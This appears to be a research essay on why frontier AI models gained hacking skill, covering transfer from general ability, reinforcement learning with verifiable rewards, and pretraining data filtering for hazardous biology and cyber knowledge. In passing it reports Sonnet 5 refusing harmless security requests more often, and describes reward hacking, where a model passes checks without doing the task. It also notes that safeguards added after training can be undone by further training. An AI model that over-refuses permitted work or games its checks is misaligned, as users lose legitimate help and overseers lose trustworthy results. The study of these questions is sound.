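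Newer training text is another possible explanation. Opus 5's training data runs to May 2026, so it may include public discussion of flaws that researchers found earlier that year.

### What Anthropic has said about the Mythos models

Anthropic has given the same explanation for Mythos Preview's skill as for Opus 5's. When the company announced the model on 7 April 2026, Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic had not explicitly trained it for these abilities, which they called "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". They said the same improvements made the model better at both fixing and exploiting vulnerabilities.

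This claim is weaker than the one about Opus 5. A developer that avoids training on cyber tasks rules out deliberate security exercises, but one that doesn't explicitly train a model to exploit software may still include some among a great many programming tasks. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 describes the training data only in general terms, and its cyber section doesn't mention whether the company trained the model on security tasks.

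In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz says the model is weak at the most dangerous tasks partly because Anthropic avoided relevant training. This explanation would make sense if Mythos 5 had received such training, but Anthropic's published account doesn't establish that it did.

The size of the April jump is a reason to doubt that steady general improvement was the whole cause. Carlini and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 produced working Firefox exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181. A task with many steps can magnify a small improvement, but only so far. Under the independence assumption, whatever the number of steps,

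fall in failure rate per step ≈ ln(old success rate) ÷ ln(new success rate)

Raising the success rate from about 1% to 70.8% requires the failure rate at each step to fall about 13-fold. Anthropic released the two models two months apart. If time horizons doubled every four months, in line with METR's recent trend, failure rates would fall only about 1.4-fold in that time.

The same calculation for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, which are also about two months apart, gives a nearly fourfold fall. Even the model that Anthropic kept away from cyber tasks improved faster on this test than it would have with steady progress. A likely reason is a single hard step near the end, since Opus 4.8 often gained partial control but rarely finished. General reasoning may have become good enough to get past that step, or Anthropic may have trained the Mythos models for it, directly or indirectly. The published results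 fit both explanations.

### Sonnet 5, where transfer was patchy

Anthropic also says that it did not deliberately train Sonnet 5, its cheaper and less capable model from June 2026, on cybersecurity tasks. The model was clearly better than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, at programming, online research and professional work. If these gains carried over to security automatically, it should also have improved on every security test.

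| Test | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: at least a crash | 31.6% | 54.5% |
| ExploitBench: steps completed | 24% | 31% |
| Firefox 147: at least partial control | 8.8% | 13.2% |
| CyberGym: reproduced a known flaw | 65.2% | 52.7% |

Sonnet 5 improved on three of the four tests. The gain in unguided discovery was large, but the difference on the Firefox test (33 attempts out of 250 against 22) could be chance. Sonnet 5 never built a complete exploit on ExploitBench or the Firefox test. This is roughly what we would expect if ordinary programming skill carries over to discovery first, and to exploitation only when a model is much stronger.

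The 12.5-point drop on CyberGym is harder to explain. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks, so the drop is far too large to be chance. It is odd for a model to get much better at finding flaws by itself but much worse at reproducing flaws from a description.

Refusals may partly explain Sonnet 5's lower security scores. In separate tests of Sonnet 5 as a programming agent, Anthropic found that it refused harmless security requests more often than Sonnet 4.6 did. Switching off the external filters doesn't remove a tendency to refuse that the model learned in training. Sonnet 4.6 may also have had more relevant training. On either explanation, a model's security scores can fall while its general ability rises.

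### How much transfer explains

Opus 5's scores give a rough measure of how much general skill carries over to hacking. In log-odds, Opus 5 covered about 96% of the distance from Opus 4.8's score to Mythos 5's at discovery on OSS-Fuzz, 75% on ExploitBench, 56% on the Firefox exploits and 45% on CyScenarioBench. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 have nearly equal scores for general ability, so all four figures would be close to 100% if general ability alone determined hacking skill.

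Transfer could therefore account for almost all of the progress in discovery and roughly half to three-quarters of the progress in exploitation. These figures assume that all of Opus 5's gains came from general training. If newer text about security contributed, or if Anthropic had been holding back the earlier Opus models, the true shares are lower.

The remaining quarter to half of the exploitation gap could come from Mythos 5's size, skills that the general index doesn't measure, or training on security tasks. No developer is known to have avoided training a comparable model on biology, so the share due to transfer in that domain is unknown.

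## Why machine-checkable rewards favour some domains

In mathematics, programming and software exploitation, unlike in most laboratory work, a computer can often check within minutes whether an attempt succeeded. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains models on the results of such checks, so it should work best where the checks are fast, inexpensive to run and hard to pass without succeeding at the task. If that is why models have become so good at exploiting software, they should also have improved quickly in harmless fields where success is easy to check, and more slowly in dangerous fields where it isn't.

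### How a model learns from a check

Suppose a developer wants a model to write a function that sorts a list of numbers. The developer prepares tests, such as a short jumbled list, an empty list and a list with repeated numbers, and a program compares each result with the correct order. The model then writes eight versions of the function, which differ because a language model picks each word partly at random. A version that passes every test earns a reward of 1, and any other version earns 0.

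The next step is to compare each attempt with the rest of its group. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a widely used way of doing this. For each attempt, the training software calculates an advantage:

A = (r − mean) ÷ standard deviation

Here r is the attempt's reward, the mean is the group's average reward, and the standard deviation measures how much the group's rewards differ. The software then adjusts the model's weights to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

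If two of the eight versions work, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success then has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each failure −0.25 ÷ 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The model becomes more likely to write functions like the two that worked, without having been shown a correct one.

| Successes in 8 attempts | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
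|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Training reinforces a successful attempt most strongly when it is the model's only success on a question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a bias of the method, because dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always or almost never gets right.

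If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero. The software then sets every advantage to zero, so the model learns nothing from the group.

### Why some prior skill is necessary

Groups that teach nothing are common on hard tasks. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, give the formula. If a model succeeds with probability q on each of G attempts, then

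chance of learning nothing = q^G + (1 − q)^G

The chance that all eight independent attempts at a task fail is under 1% if the model solves the task half the time, 43% if it solves it 10% of the time, 66% at 5%, and 92% at 1%.

This kind of training therefore works only if the model can already solve some of the problems. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model that DeepSeek trained without any examples of human reasoning, using 16 attempts per question. The model solved 15.6% of the problems in AIME, an American school mathematics contest, before this training and 77.9% by the end. If each attempt has a 15.6% chance of success, all 16 will fail only about 7% of the time. If the chance were 0.1%, all 16 would fail about 98% of the time, and the model would learn nothing from those attempts.

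Progress in a field could look sudden because models need a few initial successes to learn from. If general improvement raises a model's success rate on a hard type of task from 0.1% to 10%, the share of groups of eight attempts with at least one success rises from under 1% to 57%. Training that achieved almost nothing with one generation of models may therefore work well with the next.

Developers can make rewards easier to earn by starting with easier tasks or giving partial credit. Mehta and Chen's team at Surge AI, a company that sells training data, rewarded a programming model for the fraction of new requirements its code met, so meeting 3 of 12 scored 0.25. But if the code broke anything that had worked before, it scored zero, so the model couldn't earn credit for new features by damaging old ones.

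The check also has to be hard to fool. A "sorting function" that stored the right answers to the test lists would pass every test without sorting anything. Researchers call this reward hacking. DeepSeek tried to limit it in mathematics and programming by using fixed rules, such as comparing final answers and running test cases, instead of a second neural network as a judge. It had no such rules for general helpfulness, so it trained neural judges but used them only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final round of training, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

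### Which fields are easiest to check

In the essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei lists five properties that help: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks the solution's quality, and solutions can be ranked as better or worse.

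The ranking below applies these ideas to six fields. It is a judgement about typical work in each field, not a measurement.

| Field, easiest first | Time and cost of a check | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Seconds, almost free | Nearly perfect for numerical answers and formal proofs, lower for proofs in ordinary prose |
| Programming | Seconds to minutes, cheap | Good, though tests miss some faults |
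| Software exploitation | Often minutes, cheap | Good for whether an attacker gained access, poor for whether defenders would have noticed |
| Computational chemistry | Minutes to days of computing | Good where the theory is accurate, otherwise approximate |
| Computational biology | Minutes to days of computing | Moderate, because a prediction that fits existing data may still be wrong about living cells |
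| Laboratory biology | Days to weeks, plus staff and materials | Low for a single experiment, which can fail for many reasons |

The order of programming and software exploitation is debatable, because some programming is harder to check than some exploitation. Whether a website is pleasant to use, for example, is a matter of taste. But mathematics, at the top of the ranking, is far easier to check than laboratory biology, at the bottom. A computer could grade millions of mathematics answers in the time it takes to grow one batch of cells.

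In software security, exploitation is easier to check than discovery. Running an exploit shows whether it works, while a suspected flaw may be a false alarm and needs an expert to investigate it. Training on security tasks with verifiable rewards should therefore help most with exploitation, whereas skill from ordinary programming helps most with discovery. That would fit the April 2026 jump and Mythos 5's lead over Opus 5, both of which were clearest in exploitation, though a difference in model size could also explain the lead.

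Wei supports the rule by pointing out that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that most of them are easy to check. This evidence is weaker than it seems because, as Wei also notes, a benchmark that is hard to check would struggle to become popular. Popular benchmarks therefore include few hard-to-check tasks on which AI could have failed.

### Mathematics as a control

Mathematics can help separate the effect of checkability from that of hazard. It is the easiest of the six fields to check, and hardly anyone could use a better proof to cause mass harm. If AI improved especially fast at some subjects because they were dangerous, mathematics should not have shared in the gains.

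AI improved very quickly at mathematics. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard problems with answers that a program can check. Benjamin Todd, whose *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) reviews 18 months of AI forecasts, had predicted a top score of 32% by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A day later, the proof was available in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November.

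Mythos Preview became famous for hacking, but it also made a large gain in mathematics. *Claude Mythos Preview* (Bennett, 2026) reports that it scored 97.6% on the 2026 United States mathematical olympiad, against 42.3% for Opus 4.6, a more than 50-fold increase in the odds of success. On ExploitGym, the exploitation benchmark, the odds rose about 12-fold between the same two models.

The olympiad result shows that the model improved sharply at mathematics as well as at hacking. It doesn't show that the improvement in mathematics was larger, because an olympiad has only a few problems and odds calculated from a near-perfect score are unreliable. Part of the gain may also have been catching up, since Claude models had been weak at mathematics relative to their general ability.

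Mathematics is an imperfect control because it differs from laboratory biology in more than checkability. Developers have put a great deal of effort into mathematics because they value it as a test of reasoning, and some of the gains may come from that effort or from the large amount of mathematics in the training text. The comparison still shows that a field does not have to be dangerous for AI to improve at it this fast.

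### Was Mythos Preview trained to hack?

Anthropic says it didn't explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack and attributes the model's hacking abilities to general improvement. In April 2026, an AI researcher outside the company argued that these abilities came mainly from direct training on security tasks with verifiable rewards. The researcher called the argument highly speculative and had no inside information.

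Mythos Preview's gains were enormous in security, substantial in programming and smaller in most other areas. In the researcher's experience, building a larger model improves all skills modestly, while a spike in one skill usually comes from training aimed at that skill. Security would suit such training because checking whether an attack has worked is much easier than devising one. Anthropic also had a strong record of training models to write software, so security would have been a natural next step.

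The weakest part of this argument is the inference that a spike in capability came from targeted training. Opus 5 also improved sharply at exploitation, without deliberate cyber training. The olympiad score is a reason to doubt that the gains outside security and programming were small, though developers commonly train on mathematics.

Other evidence favours the hypothesis. General skill accounts for only part of the exploitation gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, and exploitation has the clearest checks of any part of security. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a newsletter article, reported that Anthropic didn't train Mythos Preview on security-related tasks, but Anthropic's own claim is weaker.

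Anthropic's account of whether there was a deliberate programme deserves more weight than an outsider's, but neither account shows how much security work was in the training. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the share of reinforcement learning tasks that involved security, or by saying there were none.

### OpenAI's direct training

OpenAI has been more explicit. In December 2025, *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) linked the programming model's stronger security skills to general progress. Seven weeks later, *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) described its successor as "the first we've directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities". The statement covers finding flaws, not exploiting them, and doesn't specify whether the training used verifiable rewards or worked examples.

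If direct training always produced a leap, GPT-5.3-Codex should have stood out in security. OpenAI's announcement compares it with GPT-5.2, the company's general model of the time:

| Test | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Growth in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified: operating a computer through its screen | 37.9% | 64.7% | 3.0-fold |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0: working with typed commands | 62.2% | 77.3% | 2.1-fold |
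| Capture-the-flag security contests | 67.7% | 77.6% | 1.7-fold |
| SWE-Lancer: paid programming jobs | 74.6% | 81.4% | 1.5-fold |
| SWE-Bench Pro: real software problems | 55.6% | 56.8% | 1.05-fold |
| GDPval: office work in 44 occupations | 70.9% | 70.9% | None |

The security score rose, but less than the scores for operating a computer and working with typed commands. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex only matched GPT-5.2-Codex on professional-level contests, where each model gets 12 tries at each challenge. Direct training may have made the model succeed more often on challenges it could already sometimes solve, without enabling it to solve many new ones. OpenAI hasn't said how much security training it did, so the small effect could also be due to a small amount of training.

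The April 2026 jump came two months after OpenAI announced its first directly trained model, so direct training may have contributed. But OpenAI hasn't published how it trained GPT-5.5 for security, and many other things changed in the same months.

### Biology and work that is hard to check

If checkability matters, GPT-5.3-Codex, which improved at computer work, should have gained little in laboratory know-how. OpenAI found that it performed about as well as GPT-5.2-Codex on questions about practical knowledge that is rarely written down. It also scored about the same on TroubleshootingBench, which tests whether models can find mistakes that scientists have added to descriptions of experiments they carried out themselves.

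On another test, ProtocolQA, models have to find errors in published laboratory procedures and explain how to fix them. OpenAI removed the multiple-choice answers to make it harder. None of the models it tested reached 42%, the median score of 19 scientists with PhDs and laboratory experience.

These results are weaker evidence than they look. OpenAI built GPT-5.3-Codex for programming, so it may have gained little in biology because OpenAI didn't train it on the subject. The model also declined to answer, or answered only in part, 8.3% of the questions about practical knowledge, compared with 0.1% for GPT-5.2-Codex. This difference could hide a small gain on that test.

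DeepSeek's experiment is a cleaner case because its first model's reinforcement learning used only mathematics, programming and logic tasks with rule-based checks. The model also became good at graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It remained limited at writing and answering open-ended questions, which DeepSeek attributed to its narrow training. DeepSeek had to add other kinds of training to produce a model that wrote well.

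In biology, how easily a result can be checked depends on the type of work. Exam-style questions have an answer key, and a model can often reach the answer by reasoning. Work with biological data is harder to check, because a computer can run the analysis but can't confirm that the prediction holds in a living cell. Laboratory work is the hardest to check, because the tests are slow, expensive and noisy. Models' performance follows the same order, with the best results on exam-style questions and the worst in the laboratory.

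Differences in the amount of published text and the need for manual skill would produce much the same order, so the evidence from biology supports the checkability explanation but does not distinguish it from these two. If the ranking holds for chemistry, progress should be faster on calculations than on practical work, but there is no laboratory trial to test this against.

Perhaps the most telling result outside science comes from GDPval, the office-work test. Its tasks include presentations and spreadsheets, whose quality is partly a matter of judgement. GPT-5.3-Codex only equalled GPT-5.2 on GDPval, though it was much better at operating a computer. METR similarly found in November 2026 that models were weaker on tasks that call for judgement.

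### New skill, or old skill made reliable?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives a model new abilities or mainly draws out what it learned in pretraining. If it mainly draws them out, a model that looks harmless may already have a dangerous skill that a modest amount of further training could reveal. If it creates new abilities, tests run before this training are less useful for predicting what the finished model will be able to do.

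Some of the best evidence that reinforcement learning draws out abilities a model already has comes from *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The paper compares a small open model with a copy that had received reinforcement learning on mathematics. The training raised the success rate on 120 contest problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then had the original model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two models' preferred next tokens differed. This changed only about 4% of tokens but recovered 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the original model to begin with the word "Alright", as the trained one did, recovered 35% by itself.

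The untrained model could evidently do most of the mathematics once the trained model steered it in the right direction. But the 4% of tokens that were swapped doesn't measure how much skill the trained model contributed, because each swap changes everything that follows. The solutions also became almost twice as long. Choosing the right direction at a few critical points may be the hardest part of solving a problem, and the trained model made those choices.

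Another approach is to give both models many attempts. If the untrained model eventually solves everything that the trained one does, training has only made success more frequent. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) allowed up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Most often, the trained model did better than the untrained model with one attempt but worse with 1,024, which means it had become more reliable but could solve a narrower range of problems.

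There were exceptions on tasks the untrained model rarely solved. On a planning puzzle called BoxNet, training on mathematics raised one model's success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with a single attempt, and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts. The researchers also compared solution methods on 240 questions. The trained model used fewer methods per question, but 12.7% of its answers used a method absent from the untrained model's 16 answers to the same question. Some of those methods may have been too rare to appear in 16 answers.

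In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that making existing skills reliable can create a new ability. They invented systems of algebra that no model could have seen, trained models only on single operations, and tested them on problems with two to five operations. Success on the longer problems closely followed the product of the success rates on the individual steps. In their example, a model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time, while a model that gets each step right 70% of the time solves it 16.8% of the time.

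Part of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as an ability. The first of these models would need about 950 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success, and the second would need 13. Training added nothing if any success rate above zero counts as an ability, but it added a new ability if a user must be able to succeed within a reasonable number of attempts.

The second view is more useful for judging danger, because a skill that costs 70 times less to use is available to many more people. The first view still matters to evaluators, because a handful of attempts can miss a skill that the model has and that further training would make reliable.

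### How far the gains spread

Within programming, the gains from training on checkable tasks spread quite far beyond the training set, which makes this training matter more for hazardous domains. Mehta and colleagues trained an open model on 1,700 programming tasks, and it improved on all six benchmarks they tested, none of which shared tasks with the training set. Its score rose from 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE, which tests adding new features to existing software. On 20 projects that can take an AI many hours, it went from one success to five.

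Most of the original model's failures on DeepSWE were near-misses, and the median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. After training, the model was better at covering every requirement, testing its own work and leaving working code intact. Mehta and colleagues conclude that it learned how to finish work more than it learned new facts about programming. Surge AI has a commercial interest in showing that its data works, but the improvement is too consistent to be chance.

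Verifiable rewards aren't always better than other training, even in programming. *LUMOS* (2026) compared reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples. Reinforcement learning was clearly ahead in mathematics. In programming it had no consistent advantage, and on one benchmark the supervised model usually did better. An automatic check therefore doesn't guarantee rapid progress, which also depends on how much can be learned from a pass or fail about what the model did right or wrong.

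*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) found that training models to disprove false mathematical statements also helped them on ordinary mathematics tests. It attributes this transfer to reinforcement learning rather than to the imitation stage before it. On one test, though, much of the early improvement came from learning to present answers in the expected format.

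Training in one field has much less predictable effects on other fields. Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the Qwen model's training improved its programming but not all of its other skills. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also found only limited gains outside mathematics, although reinforcement learning damaged other skills less than imitation did.

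These experiments used harmless tasks and mostly small models, so they can't show how much a frontier model's hacking improves when its developer trains it on ordinary software. They suggest that training on one kind of work most improves performance on similar kinds. Programming is very similar to software exploitation, and developers have strong commercial reasons to keep training models on it. Among the fields where a computer can easily check the work, none is as similar to laboratory biology as programming is to exploitation.

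## What training data contributes

Transfer and reinforcement learning both build on what a model learned in pretraining, and pretraining covers some subjects far more fully than others. A developer could weaken a hazardous ability that depends on particular texts by leaving them out of the pretraining data, but this would do little if the ability depends on general skill.

### An uneven written record

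Nearly everything a programmer produces is text. A public software project often includes the code, bug reports, discussion of each bug and the change that fixed it. Security researchers also publish accounts of flaws once developers have fixed them, and capture-the-flag players write up their solutions. A model trained on this text can learn from the work itself as well as from descriptions of it.

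The scientific literature is also very large, but it mostly describes work done elsewhere, such as in a laboratory. A paper on growing cells gives the conditions and the result but rarely records how the cells looked when something began to go wrong. Scientists learn much of the skill of recognizing such problems from one another, in person. A model trained on text should therefore be strong on biological facts and weaker at guiding hands-on work, which fits the results of the question tests and of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. The same presumably applies to chemistry.

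Developers skew the mix further by choosing how often to repeat each kind of text. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes in unusual detail the 23.8 trillion tokens used to pretrain Beam, a model whose weights anyone can download.

| Kind of text | Share of the distinct text | Share of training | Average number of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English web pages | 40% | 35% | 1.5 |
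| Web pages in other languages | 12% | 5% | 0.7 |
| Code | 27% | 35% | 2.3 |
| Science, engineering and mathematics | 20% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Other | 1% | 1% | 0.8 |

Code and science made up less than half of the text Reflection AI collected but almost 60% of what Beam trained on. Even routine cleaning can change the balance. Reflection AI calculated that the rules many developers use to discard poor web pages would have removed 80% to 88% of its web text on code, science and mathematics, about 1.8 trillion tokens. A developer who applied those rules only to improve quality would probably get a less technical model, and perhaps a less hazardous one.

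The breakdown doesn't show how much of the code concerned security or how much of the science concerned pathogens and poisons. Most developers publish much less. Anthropic describes the pretraining data of Claude Sonnet 5.5, a model from September 2026, as "large, diverse datasets". Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, told Fortune (2025) that companies keep such details secret because of competition and copyright risks. Outsiders therefore usually can't tell whether a model is good at a subject because it trained on a lot of text about it.

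### Removing a subject

Researchers can test the effect of data directly by training two models in the same way, except that one gets no text on a chosen subject. If the models perform differently on that subject but not on others, the missing text is the likely cause.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered dual-use biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. They had a language model compile a list of specialised terms from about 24,000 scientific documents, then dropped every training document that contained at least two of the terms. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. They trained the filtered and unfiltered models on 550 billion tokens each.

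The unfiltered model scored about 50% on the biology questions of WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge that Ren and colleagues also used. That result is weaker than it looks, because guessing among the four answers scores 25% and O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore made stricter versions of the test, including one in which the model rates each possible answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version.

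The filtered models showed no net loss on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology. They also seem not to have learned the filtered-out facts. Safeguards added after training tend to suppress knowledge that is still in the model, so further training can undo them quickly. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much further training as models with the best such safeguards.

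Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic found a much smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). They removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of a model whose size they give only as "medium". The model's WMDP score fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Its scores on ordinary tests, including tests of harmless chemistry and biology, did not fall significantly.

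Anthropic calls this a 33% reduction because it counts only the part of the score above chance, which fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. A rough correction for guessing shows how little the model knew in the first place:

share of answers known = (score − 25%) ÷ 75%

If a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly, as the formula assumes, the unfiltered model knew about 12% of the answers and the filtered one about 8%. By the same formula, someone who always chose the longest answer in the biology section would appear to know 28% of the answers there. An experiment on a model that knows so little can't show how well the same filter would work on a strong model.

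When filtering, O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little, while Chen and colleagues chose a setting that left ordinary science scores intact. Chen and colleagues also found it hard to predict which filter would work. Of the methods they tried, asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet to apply a written definition of harmful text sorted artificial examples best. But when they added it as a second check on real documents, the resulting filter slightly raised the hazardous score. They suspect the artificial examples were too unlike real training text.

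Filtering whole documents can also miss a few informative sentences in an otherwise harmless document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, point out that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from phrases scattered through English web pages, so they removed individual tokens instead. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they filtered out medicine as a harmless stand-in and tried to preserve the models' knowledge of biology, a closely related subject.

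The largest filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. An AI judge rated their free-form answers to health questions about ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's. Filtered models still learned to refuse medical questions, and did so better than unfiltered ones, which counters a common worry that a model has to know about a danger to recognise it.

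Rathi and Radford also compared the training computation that filtered and unfiltered models needed. A model trained on unfiltered text could predict medical writing as well as their largest token-filtered model after about one seven-thousandth of the training computation. For document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth. The 7,000-fold figure somewhat overstates the effect of token filtering because it is based on predicting the same kind of token that the training skipped, so the exam results are better evidence. Still, filtering became more effective as the models grew, so the larger ones were not making up for the missing text by inferring its content from the rest.

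### What a filtered model can still do

These experiments show that factual knowledge is partly separable from general ability, even when the subjects are as close as medicine and biology. The filtered models tested by O'Brien and colleagues had lost facts about biology but could still read and reason about it. They did well on 1,000 questions about biology papers when given a summary containing each answer.

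An AI agent that can search the web may therefore find what its training left out. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the added danger may be small, because a person could use the same search engine. That argument is weaker if the hard part is understanding the documents, because the model helps with that. Someone who can change a model's weights could also train it on the missing subject. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of retraining their models withstood is not very large in absolute terms, though good data for such retraining may be hard to get.

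Filtering seems to work less well on behaviour. In earlier studies, removing toxic text from the training data sometimes made models easier to push into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise facts come from a few documents that a filter can catch, while broad tendencies can form without relying on any particular document. Skills such as planning and finding errors are probably more like tendencies, since so many kinds of text involve them.

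A model may also know a lot about a hazardous domain even if its developer says it filtered the training data. According to Fortune, OpenAI filtered the pretraining data of gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model of August 2025, for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". The model still scored 86.3% on WMDP's biology questions in Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), almost the same as the best model in the comparison. OpenAI may have removed only the most dangerous text. WMDP leaves out the most sensitive information and tests related knowledge, so a narrow filter could work as intended and barely change the score.

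### Code World Model and Beam

Some models are much weaker in one hazardous domain than in another, which gives further evidence about data. Code World Model is a model with 32 billion weights that Meta built for writing and reasoning about code. Meta compared it with three other open models:

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP chemistry | WMDP cybersecurity | Cybench hacking contests solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
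| Code World Model (coding) | 78.1% | 64.6% | 63.6% | 10 of 40 |
| Qwen3-Coder (coding) | 83.2% | 65.9% | 69.0% | 10 of 40 |
| gpt-oss-120b (general) | 86.3% | 73.3% | 61.4% | 11 of 40 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (general) | 86.4% | 76.5% | 70.5% | 7 of 40 |

Specialisation explains the biology and chemistry scores better than filtering does. The two coding models have the lowest scores in both subjects, while gpt-oss-120b, whose developer filtered its training data for biosecurity, is near the top. Size probably accounts for some of Code World Model's weakness in biology, but it can't explain much in chemistry, where Qwen3-Coder scored only 1.3 points higher with 15 times as many weights (480 billion).

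In cybersecurity, Llama 4 Maverick did best on the knowledge questions and worst in the problem-solving contests, while gpt-oss-120b did the opposite. With only 40 contests, though, a difference between 7 and 10 could be luck. Llama 4 Maverick also did better than Code World Model in Meta's test on ten practice machines, despite doing worse in the contests. No model fully broke into any of the machines, but Llama 4 Maverick completed 54% of the intermediate steps on average and Code World Model 41%. The comparison gives at most weak support to the idea that training on code makes up for missing security knowledge.

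Beam's low score on WMDP's chemistry questions is harder to explain. It scored 62.4%, in a group of open models that ranged from 58.6% to 78.2%. Filtering is unlikely to be the reason, because Reflection AI removed duplicates, personal data and sexual content from the pretraining text but lists detection of individual harms as future work.

A focus on code does not fit well either, since about a quarter of Beam's training text was scientific. Beam also came first among 13 open models on a test of practical laboratory knowledge about dangerous human pathogens. It scored 61%, about twice the typical score of expert biologists, although four other models scored within a point of it. It came only eighth on ordinary molecular biology.

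The format of the chemistry test may have hurt Beam. Models had to choose a letter without writing out any reasoning, whereas the biology tests let them reason at length. Reflection AI used a great deal of reinforcement learning to train Beam's reasoning, which Beam couldn't use on this test. But the other models faced the same restriction, so Beam's low score has no clear explanation. The score also isn't comparable with Code World Model's 64.6%, because Meta let models write out their answers.

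Reflection AI ran a trial in which 20 people without scientific training had five hours to plan laboratory work on a dangerous virus, with help from either Beam or Kimi K3, another open model. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi K3 users scored zero. The trial had no group without AI and involved no laboratory work, so it can't show how much either model helped. But it suggests that a model can have extensive knowledge of pathogens and still not enable a beginner to produce a workable plan.

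The dangerous material that Reflection AI reports removing from the training data of its model Beam was about hacking, and included collections of exploits, malicious code and descriptions of attackers' methods. Beam still did better than every other Western open model on 50 private hacking challenges, though not as well as the strongest open models worldwide. It solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges and about half of the medium ones, but not the single expert-level one.

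Reflection AI hasn't said how much text it excluded, and there is no unfiltered version of Beam to compare with. The exclusion may have reduced the model's skill somewhat. But if hacking depended on the excluded text as heavily as the biology scores in O'Brien and colleagues' study depended on biology papers, Beam should have scored near the bottom. More than a third of its training text was code, and it had further training in fixing software and working with typed commands, all of which builds skills an attacker also needs.

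### Opus 4.7 and the attempt to reduce hacking skill

Anthropic tried to weaken hacking ability more directly in Opus 4.7. When it released the model in April 2026, it wrote that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, meaning to reduce them more than other abilities. It did not say whether this involved removing text from the training data, changing the later training or something else. The attempt therefore tests whether hacking can be separated from general skill, but it may not test the effect of training data.

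The table compares Opus 4.7 with its predecessor. The scores for ordinary work come from The Decoder, and the hacking scores come from *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz's review of the system card.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Change in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro: real software problems | 53.4% | 64.3% | 1.6-fold |
| OfficeQA Pro: questions about documents | 57.1% | 80.6% | 3.1-fold |
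| Cybench: hacking contests | 96% | 96% | None |
| CyberGym: reproducing a known flaw | 74% | 73% | Slight fall |
| Firefox 147: partial exploit | 22.8% | 45.2% | 2.8-fold |
| Firefox 147: complete exploit | 0.8% | 1.2% | 1.5-fold |

The attempt may have worked, but the evidence is limited. Opus 4.7 became better at programming and office work but no better on Cybench or CyberGym. The Cybench result is weak evidence because both models had nearly saturated the benchmark. The CyberGym result is stronger evidence, but scores on it can stall for other reasons. Sonnet 5's CyberGym score later fell too, though Anthropic announced no attempt to reduce that model's hacking ability.

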